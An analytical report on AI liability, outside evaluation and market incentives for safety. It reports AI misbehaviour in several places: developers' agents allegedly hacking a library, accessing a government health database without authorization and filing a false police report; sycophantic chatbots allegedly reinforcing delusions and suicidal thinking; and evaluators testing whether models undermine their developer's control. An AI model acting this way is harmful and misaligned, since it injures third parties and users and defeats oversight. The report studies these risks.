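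Rapid growth would make a loss of users harder to detect. If a developer's user numbers normally grow by 5 percent a month and an incident drives away 5 percent of its users, the total barely changes. Researchers would have to estimate how fast the total would have grown without the incident, which is difficult in a young industry where a new model can change demand within weeks. Borenstein and Zimmerman had years of traffic data for established airlines, and their estimate was still uncertain.

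Event studies of AI have mostly measured how investors react to progress. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around the release of major models, including those from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Shares that usually rise with the AI industry did especially well around these releases.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at news about what AI agents can do. Around one such news event, on February 24, 2026, share prices fell most at companies that stood to lose revenue if AI sped up the modernization of their clients' software and systems. The paper calls this evidence exploratory. Both studies suggest that investors respond to AI news when it affects companies' future sales, but neither shows whether they would respond to an accident.

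OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in April 2025, so nobody could do an event study of the GPT-4o episode. Even when a developer's shares trade publicly, an event study's result can depend heavily on what researchers compare them with. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one company can also move its competitors' shares, which may make the study overstate or understate the effect.

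Suppose a developer's shares fall by 4 percent after an incident while the wider stock market doesn't move. The abnormal return relative to the market is −4 percent. If investors expect customers to switch to rivals, an index of AI companies might rise by 1 percent, and the abnormal return relative to that index would be −5 percent. If they expect the incident to damage the whole industry, the index might fall by 3 percent, and the same 4 percent fall in the developer's shares would be an abnormal return of only −1 percent.

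Without measurements, it is unclear how strongly customers react. Some business customers may well have canceled contracts after an AI product failed and told only the developer. But supporters of the airline comparison can't yet point to an AI incident with a measured loss of customers like Jeju Air's.

### What buyers can find out

Airlines can't hide a plane crash, but many AI failures don't become public, and even people who track them miss some. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public list, added about 100 incidents between August and October 2025, from deepfake scams to leaks of personal data. But *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors caused by AI systems since 2010, none of which appeared in that database or in three similar ones.

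Buyers may learn more from outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety information public because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. METR will examine this information and publish its conclusions about the risks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto those conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can make METR remove certain sensitive findings.

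These removals can be extensive. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The report gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

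Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. If so, competition gave Anthropic a reason to withhold evidence about risk, and readers have to trust METR's judgment because they can't check it.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

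Two of the assessors have described their work:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, during training, in tests and when OpenAI uses them internally. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says OpenAI agreed to let it explain publicly what limited its work.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to its announcement of the pilot. A review like this might have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before a release.

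Critics question how much these arrangements will reveal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but points out that the agreements give them less access than employees have, although chief executive Sam Altman had pledged equal access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks such conflicts of interest would disqualify it under the rules for financial auditors.

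A hospital choosing between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would find this research hard to use, because none of it compares the two companies' products on the same scale. METR's November report on Anthropic is about the speed of AI research, Apollo Research is looking for attempts to escape control, and Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's tests. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If different evaluators could repeat the same tests at every developer, buyers could compare the results.

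An outside evaluator can discover a danger before it hurts anyone, which is a large advantage over learning from crashes. But the evaluator may have to examine more than the product on sale. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An OpenAI customer who tested the finished product thoroughly would have missed the problem for the same reason. And because the attack hit another company, that customer could have remained satisfied with the product.

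## Who is harmed by AI, and can the harm be traced to its developer?

Hugging Face could go to court over the July 2026 attack because it knew whose agents were responsible. But many people harmed by AI never find out what happened. How much a developer loses from a failure depends on who is harmed and whether anyone can trace the harm to its model.

| Who suffers | Easier to trace | Harder to trace |
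|---|---|---|
| A customer | A teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, which the developer has stored | A user makes a bad decision and never learns that the chatbot's advice was wrong |
| An outsider | A developer's own agent breaks into another organization's computers | A criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password |
| The public | A company collects data from large numbers of children | AI-written falsehoods gradually make public information less reliable |

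The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on over 100 experts, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when it falls on third parties. For example, if someone uses AI to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The report bases its argument on incentives and doesn't measure how much companies underinvest in safety. The argument is also much stronger for some harms than for others.

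### Deaths linked to chatbots

The closest AI equivalent of a plane crash is a customer's death after long conversations with a chatbot, because both the victim and the product are known. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become obsessed with one of its chatbots.

Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the suit. Judge Anne Conway ruled that they had not shown this at that early stage of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She let most of the claims proceed, including the wrongful death claim, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether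 the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October.

OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026 a California court grouped 12 of them (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The original cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to make less sycophantic in April 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health.

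Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents many of the plaintiffs, lists the claims in one of these suits. The main ones are:

- Design defect: the way OpenAI designed ChatGPT made it dangerous.
- Failure to warn: OpenAI did not tell users about the danger.
- Negligence: OpenAI did not take reasonable care in its design or its warnings.
- Wrongful death: the family should receive compensation for its loss.

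The first two claims rely on strict product liability, so a family may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But strict liability applies only if the court treats a chatbot as a product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reported that the few courts to consider software had mostly not treated it as a product unless it was part of a physical one. The paper also warned that many states mix product liability with tests that resemble negligence, which makes it less strict than it sounds.

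Even when the victim and the product are known, an AI developer can dispute that its product caused the harm. An airline can't argue that passengers killed in a plane crash might have died anyway. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after using ChatGPT. OpenAI told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

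Families suing OpenAI use the same kind of record as evidence. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

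Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which causation may be easier to prove. A woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive. Doctors know what usually happens when a patient stops taking such a drug, but they can rarely determine how one conversation affected a person's state of mind.

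Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their main charge is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful. Because this charge is about what OpenAI told the public, a state may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

By early December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the courts would hold OpenAI responsible. The suits may already influence the company through legal fees and the bad publicity a trial would bring. But OpenAI can't know how large D in Savage's formula is for a death of this kind until courts decide some of these cases.

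### When the victim never used the model

People who have never used a model can sue its developer too. In Connecticut, a former tech worker killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. Her heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the "paranoid delusions" that they say ChatGPT encouraged in him (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, 2025). The event was both a product accident, because the son used ChatGPT, and a third-party accident, because his mother was also killed. The son's estate is suing too, with the same claims as hers, according to Courthouse News. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside his mother's, which is in state court.

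An outsider who sues a developer must first show that it owed them a duty of care. American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even without a contract. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, this duty covers anyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. But they call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept", which judges sometimes use to avoid imposing liability that seems unfair.

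The plaintiff in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A developer that already knows about a specific danger is in a weaker position. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, but OpenAI had already suspended it, so the order is weak evidence that courts would make the company pay damages.

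A criminal's decision sometimes breaks the legal connection between a company and the harm. Courts now tend to excuse a company on this ground only if it could not have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI developers would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse, because many of them openly acknowledge that people could misuse their models. But some courts have protected gun makers even when a shooting was foreseeable, and states could disagree about AI in the same way. The nuclear industry has a stricter rule. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate.

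If published warnings help victims win in court, a developer might prefer to publish fewer of them. Kierans and colleagues expect the opposite, because good records help a careful company prove that it took reasonable care. The effect may differ between companies, since records help a developer only if its precautions were good.

It may also be unclear which company to sue. One company may train a model, another adapt it, a third build it into an app and a fourth supply the computers. The judge let Garcia sue Google for its part in developing Character.AI, as Campbell reports in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). Having several defendants can improve a victim's chances of being paid, but each company can blame the others, and the developer may pay only part of the damages.

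Harm is hardest to trace to a developer when it involves an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer and try to remove its safeguards. The developer may have no record of who used the copy or for what, and Bengio and colleagues note that this makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. A victim who identifies the model can still claim that its developer was negligent in releasing it. Strict liability is less likely, because courts typically don't impose it on the maker of a dangerous object that has left the maker's control.

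The victim must also prove that the harm would not have happened without the model. If a criminal uses AI to steal bank passwords, the victims may never learn that AI was involved. Even if they do, the criminal might have succeeded with a different model or with none.

Suppose that a city has 100 cases of a certain fraud each year, and that the number rises to 140 after a new model comes out, with nothing else changing. The model caused 40 frauds, but the chance that it caused any particular one is 40/140, or 29 percent. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, all 140 victims would lose and the developer would pay nothing. In general, if a model multiplies the risk by R, the chance that it caused a given case is

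(R − 1)/R

The chance that the model caused a given fraud is more than one half only if R, the number of frauds with the model divided by the number without it, is greater than 2. If frauds had risen from 100 to 250, the chance would be 60 percent, and all 250 victims could win, including the 100 whom the model had not harmed. So a developer can pay too little or too much, though a criminal's chat history might show which victims have a real claim.

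Most of these obstacles disappear when a developer's own agents do the damage. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five developers, alleges that the developers' own agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. These victims don't have to argue about what a criminal would have done without AI. But some may have lost little that a court could measure in money.

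### Small losses and damage to the public

Suppose an AI shopping assistant persuades 10 million people to overpay by $20 each. They lose $200 million, almost as much as insurers lost in the 2001 New York crash. But most would never notice, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $20.

In a class action, many people with similar claims sue together. Bernard and Hendrix describe one that a mother and her two children proposed in October 2026 over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Class actions work best when a company has done the same thing to everyone. If a chatbot gives a million people different bad advice, their cases may have too little in common to be brought together.

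State attorneys general can also sue over harm that no individual would take to court. In their suits, they cite poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking as well as deaths. Small individual losses can therefore cost a developer money if someone notices the pattern.

Compensation is harder to get for damage to public information. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that election interference, for example, doesn't translate easily into the physical injuries and property damage that courts are used to compensating. If a real campaign used a model like those El and Zou trained to win simulated votes, a voter who believed its false claims would have no obvious loss to show a judge.

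### Harm that appears years later

Economists use a discount rate to measure how much less a company cares about a payment the longer it can wait to make it. At a rate of 10 percent a year, $1.10 next year counts the same as $1 today. If a harm of H dollars will surface in t years, the company has a chance p of having to pay for it, and the discount rate is r, then the harm's weight in today's decision is

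pH/(1 + r)^t

Suppose a model does $1 billion of harm that surfaces in 15 years, with a 20 percent chance that anyone traces it to the developer. Assume that the developer would then pay for all of it. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the harm weighs

0.2 × $1 billion/1.1^15 = $200 million/4.18 ≈ $48 million

The table gives the weight of the same $1 billion for other delays and chances of tracing.

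| Chance of tracing | Harm surfaces now | In 5 years | In 15 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 million | $621 million | $239 million | $57 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $310 million | $120 million | $29 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $124 million | **$48 million** | $11 million |

Some discounting is reasonable, because society can use money it doesn't spend on prevention today for other things. But a company may discount the future more heavily than society should. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, avoiding the harm would be worth $642 million today, over 13 times the $48 million it is worth to the developer. With the invented airline's cost curve, a company that counted only the $48 million would accept about 3.7 times as much risk as one that counted the full $642 million.

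Courts can add to the delay. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a final judgment often comes several years, and sometimes decades, after a suit begins. Five more years would reduce the $48 million to about $30 million, unless the court added interest.

It is hard to know which AI harms will be slow to appear. Bengio and colleagues suggest that using AI in early life could affect how children's skills and habits develop, and note that very few studies have followed chatbot users over long periods. If such harm exists, developers might not hear about it until the children are adults.

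In a study of the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, Hiller uses the term "insidious injuries" for harm whose cause is hard to see. The disease may take years to develop, affect only some of the people exposed and have other possible causes, and the victims may live far apart. Hiller finds that powerful companies can postpone liability for such injuries and sometimes escape it.

Companies may also reorganize in advance to limit their liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined industries where workers could develop serious diseases long after exposure. A large company can leave the dangerous work to a small, separate firm. By the time workers fall ill, the small firm may be closed or have little money, while the large company's assets are safe.

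Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether companies were splitting off dangerous work into small firms to avoid liability. They used data on small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when changes in the law made liability a bigger threat. They linked these legal changes to substantial shifts in how many small corporations entered risky industries, and concluded that companies might well be splitting off dangerous work. But we can't tell from the number of new firms why people started them. Some may have been ordinary competitors that saw an opportunity when liability raised the costs of older companies.

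*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of accidental releases of toxic pollution, compared US states over time and found more encouraging evidence about liability. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, though this result depends on accounting for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted it. Small firms, which have less to lose in court, may have specialized in riskier production, but their number did not necessarily grow.

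A frontier AI developer can't easily hand its most dangerous work to a tiny company, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It could more easily leave risky uses to small deployers. A start-up that sells AI medical advice, for instance, could close before patients discover that the advice harmed them.

### Is AI easier to trace than pollution?

Supporters of market incentives can reply that AI often leaves better evidence than pollution does. Smoke from many factories mixes in the same air, so people can rarely tell whose smoke caused a disease. But a chatbot conversation usually takes place on a company's computers, which can record every word, the time and the user's account. Many AI failures also do their damage within days, so a developer would have little reason to discount the cost because of delay. Even at a 10% annual discount rate, a developer certain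 to pay for $1 billion of harm a year from now would count it as $909 million today.

This is a strong reply when the victim used a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers and suffered an obvious injury. The families suing OpenAI can argue about what ChatGPT said, while most victims of pollution have no comparable record to argue about. The reply doesn't work for open-weight models running on private computers, or for people who don't know that AI has harmed them and so have no reason to ask for the records.

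Chat records also don't show why a model said what it did. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often can't trace how an input led to a particular output, and that harm is hard to connect to specific design choices. This matters in court because claims of negligence or defective design are about the developer's choices. The developer's internal documents might help, but Kierans and colleagues point out that developers disclose little about how they test for safety and make decisions.

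Records also have to reach someone who will act on them. According to the nonprofits' complaint, OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face attack until days after it happened. News reports then said several developers were investigating dozens of similar incidents, then hundreds, and eventually thousands. If the complaint is accurate, developers had enough evidence to find many of these incidents but did not look for them until one became public.

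## What happens when the damage exceeds what a company can pay?

If court-awarded damages leave an AI developer owing more than it owns, it goes bankrupt, and the victims share what is left with its other creditors. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish it from a "disappearing defendant," whom victims never catch. Victims of a judgment-proof company know whom to sue but can't recover their full losses.

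A company that can't pay for all the damage it might cause has less incentive to prevent that damage. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell considers someone who owns $30,000 and could cause an accident with $100,000 of damage. Liability gives that person no more reason to prevent it than to prevent a $30,000 accident, because either one would cost them everything they own.

Shavell writes x for the cost of taking care, p(x) for the chance of an accident, ℓ for the harm and y for the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes

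x + p(x)ℓ

A strictly liable company with no insurance, which cares only about its average profit, instead minimizes

x + p(x)y

If a company's assets are smaller than the damage it could cause, it takes too little care, like an airline that bears only part of the damage from a crash. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all. The company may also take up activities it should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

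### A $5 trillion disaster and an $800 billion company

Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), applied this reasoning to Anthropic. In his example, quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), a criminal uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, but the company is worth only $800 billion.

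Suppose such a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $10 billion a year would cut this to 0.5 percent. Society's expected loss would fall from $50 billion a year to $25 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the company can lose only $800 billion, so its own expected loss would fall from $8 billion a year to $4 billion, and it would decline to spend $10 billion to save $4 billion.

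These figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence. If courts counted the $10 billion precaution as reasonable care, buying it would remove the company's entire $8 billion expected liability, not just half. The precaution would still cost more than it saved a company worth $800 billion, but a somewhat larger company would save enough to justify buying it.

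| Company's value | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it buy the $10 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | No |
| $1.5 trillion | $7.5 billion | $15 billion | Only under negligence |
| $2.5 trillion | $12.5 billion | $25 billion | Yes |

The company breaks even at a value of $2 trillion under strict liability and $1 trillion under negligence. Anthropic may already be worth $1 trillion. It has not yet priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, but the headline of Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* suggests that some investors expect a value of $2 trillion. However, negligence helps only if a court can tell which precautions were reasonable and whether the developer took them. If the developer did take them, the victims of a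 disaster get no compensation.

Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes. Baker replies that the incentive is large but capped. In Baker's example, a $5 trillion disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, and the company ignores any damage above $400 billion because it would be bankrupt by then. Its expected loss is $40 million, compared with $500 million for society. If early precautions reduce the risk much more than later ones, as Baker assumes, the company spends $13.3 million on prevention, when $35.2 million would be best for society.

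A company that bears 8 percent of the damage therefore still spends 38 percent of the ideal amount on precautions. But on Baker's assumptions, the remaining risk is 12.5 times as high as it should be, because the precautions the company skips would have removed most of that risk. Baker may underestimate the company's incentive to take precautions. If a $400 billion claim would bankrupt a company worth $800 billion, its shareholders would lose the full $800 billion, and the remaining risk would be about six times as high as it should be.

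A judgment-proof company also has less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70 percent of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the $800 billion company facing a $5 trillion claim, that share would be 84 percent. Shavell showed that a company that cares only about its average profit would never buy such a policy voluntarily, even at a fair price.

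### Evidence from Texas

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower tested whether oil and gas producers in Texas behave this way. Producers can contaminate water, and they have to plug wells that run dry. A small company could avoid both costs by going bankrupt. Texas then introduced an insurance requirement that made this harder.

Small producers had been drilling too much and taking too little care. After the change, they did much less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Shavell's theory predicts both effects when companies have to pay for more of the harm they cause.

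The study is good evidence that limited assets make companies less careful, but it concerns small firms and ordinary pollution. A large oil company can pay to plug its wells, so it can't easily use bankruptcy to avoid the cost. Frontier AI developers are far richer than small Texas drillers, and whether they are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster.

### Which developers could pay?

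In a December 2025 analysis, Trout takes $20 billion as the most that insurers could cover and asks which frontier AI developers could pay that much. Developers' finances have changed greatly since then. In October 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic had raised $32 billion from investors. By October 2026, the total was $141 billion, of which Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is more than six times what Anthropic would need to pay for a $20 billion disaster.

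The table compares some possible losses with the insurers' $20 billion, Anthropic's $131 billion and the $800 billion value in Ball's example. The estimates for Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19 come from Lawfare, which uses them to suggest how much damage an AI disaster could do.

| Loss | Size | Share insurers could cover | Share $131 billion would cover | Share $800 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
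| Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | All | All | All |
| Cyberattack on the US power grid | $100 billion | 20% | All | All |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 16% | All | All |
| Ball's cyberattack | $5 trillion | 0.4% | 2.6% | 16% |
| COVID-19's cost to the United States | $16 trillion | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5% |

A rich developer could pay for some very large disasters. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. The attackers would have to coordinate strikes on dozens or hundreds of targets, which GovAI considers the main obstacle.

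This helps to explain a surprising feature of Trout's analysis. Limited assets are the textbook reason for expecting companies to neglect catastrophic risks, but Trout does not count them among the main distortions in frontier AI. The main ones are:

- Developers are racing for market share.
- Safety research is expensive for the company that does it, while its rivals can use the results.
- One developer's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so no developer bears the full cost of its own carelessness.
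- Founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident.

All four can make a developer careless about a $20 billion disaster that it could easily pay for. Limited assets matter most for larger disasters. Trout (2024) wrote in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that risks too large to insure, including existential ones, create "an extreme judgment-proof problem." The two papers are compatible if the first is about disasters that a developer could survive financially and the second is about those that it couldn't.

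Anthropic's $131 billion also overstates what victims could collect. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Mills reports that some of these agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. Missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, and it might then have to repay debts early and lose access to computers. A disaster that drove customers away could therefore ruin the company even if the damages were well below $131 billion, and its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

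The $800 billion market value is an even less dependable source of compensation. Market value depends mostly on the profits investors expect, and those expectations could collapse on the day of the disaster. Shareholders would suffer that loss, which gives them a reason to want safety, but the lost value could not be used to compensate victims.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors what could go wrong. The risks take up over 90 pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Mills counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

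Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also tells investors that a single insurer, and possibly all insurers together, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise.

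Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement was less than a tenth of the $20 billion that Trout took as the insurers' limit, so a developer may have far less cover than the insurance industry could in theory provide.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. These can strengthen Anthropic's incentive to prevent moderate accidents, because it has agreed to pay for harm that the other party might otherwise bear. They add no further incentive once total losses exceed what Anthropic owns, because it couldn't pay the excess.

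These warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they have a reason to include remote ones. But the warning about insurance is harder to dismiss as a formality, because it describes a specific gap in coverage, and investors would bear the uninsured losses.

Investors bear only part of the gap, however. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. A prospectus describes the risk of that loss, but any further damage falls on people who have no reason to read it. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second prospectus.

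Unlike an ordinary company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects. In principle, they could buy the $10 billion precaution because it saves society $25 billion. But the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic's founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so the company's decisions will depend heavily on what they want.

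### A bankruptcy on a small scale

Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, was once worth over $1 billion. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of several young users. In early December, it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

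The $32 million is about 3 percent of the company's former value. At the average of $2.7 million per death from Boeing's two victim funds, it would compensate the families of about 12 victims if no other creditor took a share. It would not cover the $49.5 million that a jury awarded Samya Stumo's family.

Character.AI's owners have lost most of what the company was worth, which should frighten the owners of similar companies. But this loss doesn't help a family whose claim is still unpaid. The company says its service will continue under the buyer. Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale can usually take over a business without its old debts, so the new owner may not have to pay such claims.

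The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, and the auction price doesn't include everything available to creditors. Character.AI may have had insurance or other assets. Garcia could also sue Google, a much richer defendant. Victims of a start-up without such a partner would have to rely on what the start-up could pay.

### When nobody is left to sue

A large enough disaster would bankrupt even the richest developer. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people. Compensating each death at the average paid by Boeing's victim funds would cost $2.7 trillion, more than three times the value of Ball's $800 billion company.

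Noema notes that nobody can bring a lawsuit over human extinction, or over a catastrophe so disruptive that the legal system stops working. Law professor Gabriel Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The threat of paying for them doesn't deter companies, because everyone knows in advance that nobody will collect.

A developer worth $800 billion would lose all of it in a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage, and would lose the same amount if the disaster caused human extinction. In Savage's formula, D is $800 billion in both cases, so the company has no financial reason to spend more on preventing human extinction than on preventing its own bankruptcy.

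A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the people who run the company, which might seem a stronger deterrent than any lawsuit. LeCun's remark that people won't build AI they realize is unsafe relies on something like this. Weil answers that people don't weigh their own death as heavily as they should weigh the deaths of eight billion others and the loss of all future civilization.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that releasing a model adds a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction, and that a person would accept a one in 1,000 chance of death for $10,000. A founder who thinks only of their own safety would release the model for any profit above $10,000. But the release would have to be worth $80 trillion to compensate all eight billion people at the same rate.

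Most founders also care about their families and other people. But AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that even someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future may find their own expected loss from the risk small compared with the rewards. The risk may also seem unavoidable. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, a founder who holds back reduces the danger only slightly and gives up the whole profit.

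Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, yet his company builds some of the most capable models in the world. He may believe, perhaps correctly, that the danger would be greater if Anthropic stopped. Either way, his example shows that knowing a technology could cause human extinction doesn't by itself make people stop building it.

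### Learning from accidents that people survive

Airlines can learn from a crash because it kills almost no one outside the plane. Boeing redesigned the 737 MAX's MCAS software only after two crashes, but the new design has protected everyone who has flown on the plane since. The industry still has several fatal accidents a year to learn from.

A developer facing a rare catastrophe has no such record. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $10 billion a year cuts that to 0.5 percent, a company that declines the precaution has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster. A company that buys it has about a 95 percent chance. After ten years without a disaster, the careless company would look about as safe as the careful one and be $100 billion richer. The first clear evidence that it was less safe might be an irreversible catastrophe.

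Smaller accidents could provide that evidence earlier. If an AI system that could cause a catastrophe would first cause many smaller accidents, developers could learn from them, as airlines do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this as companies gradually trust AI with more important work.

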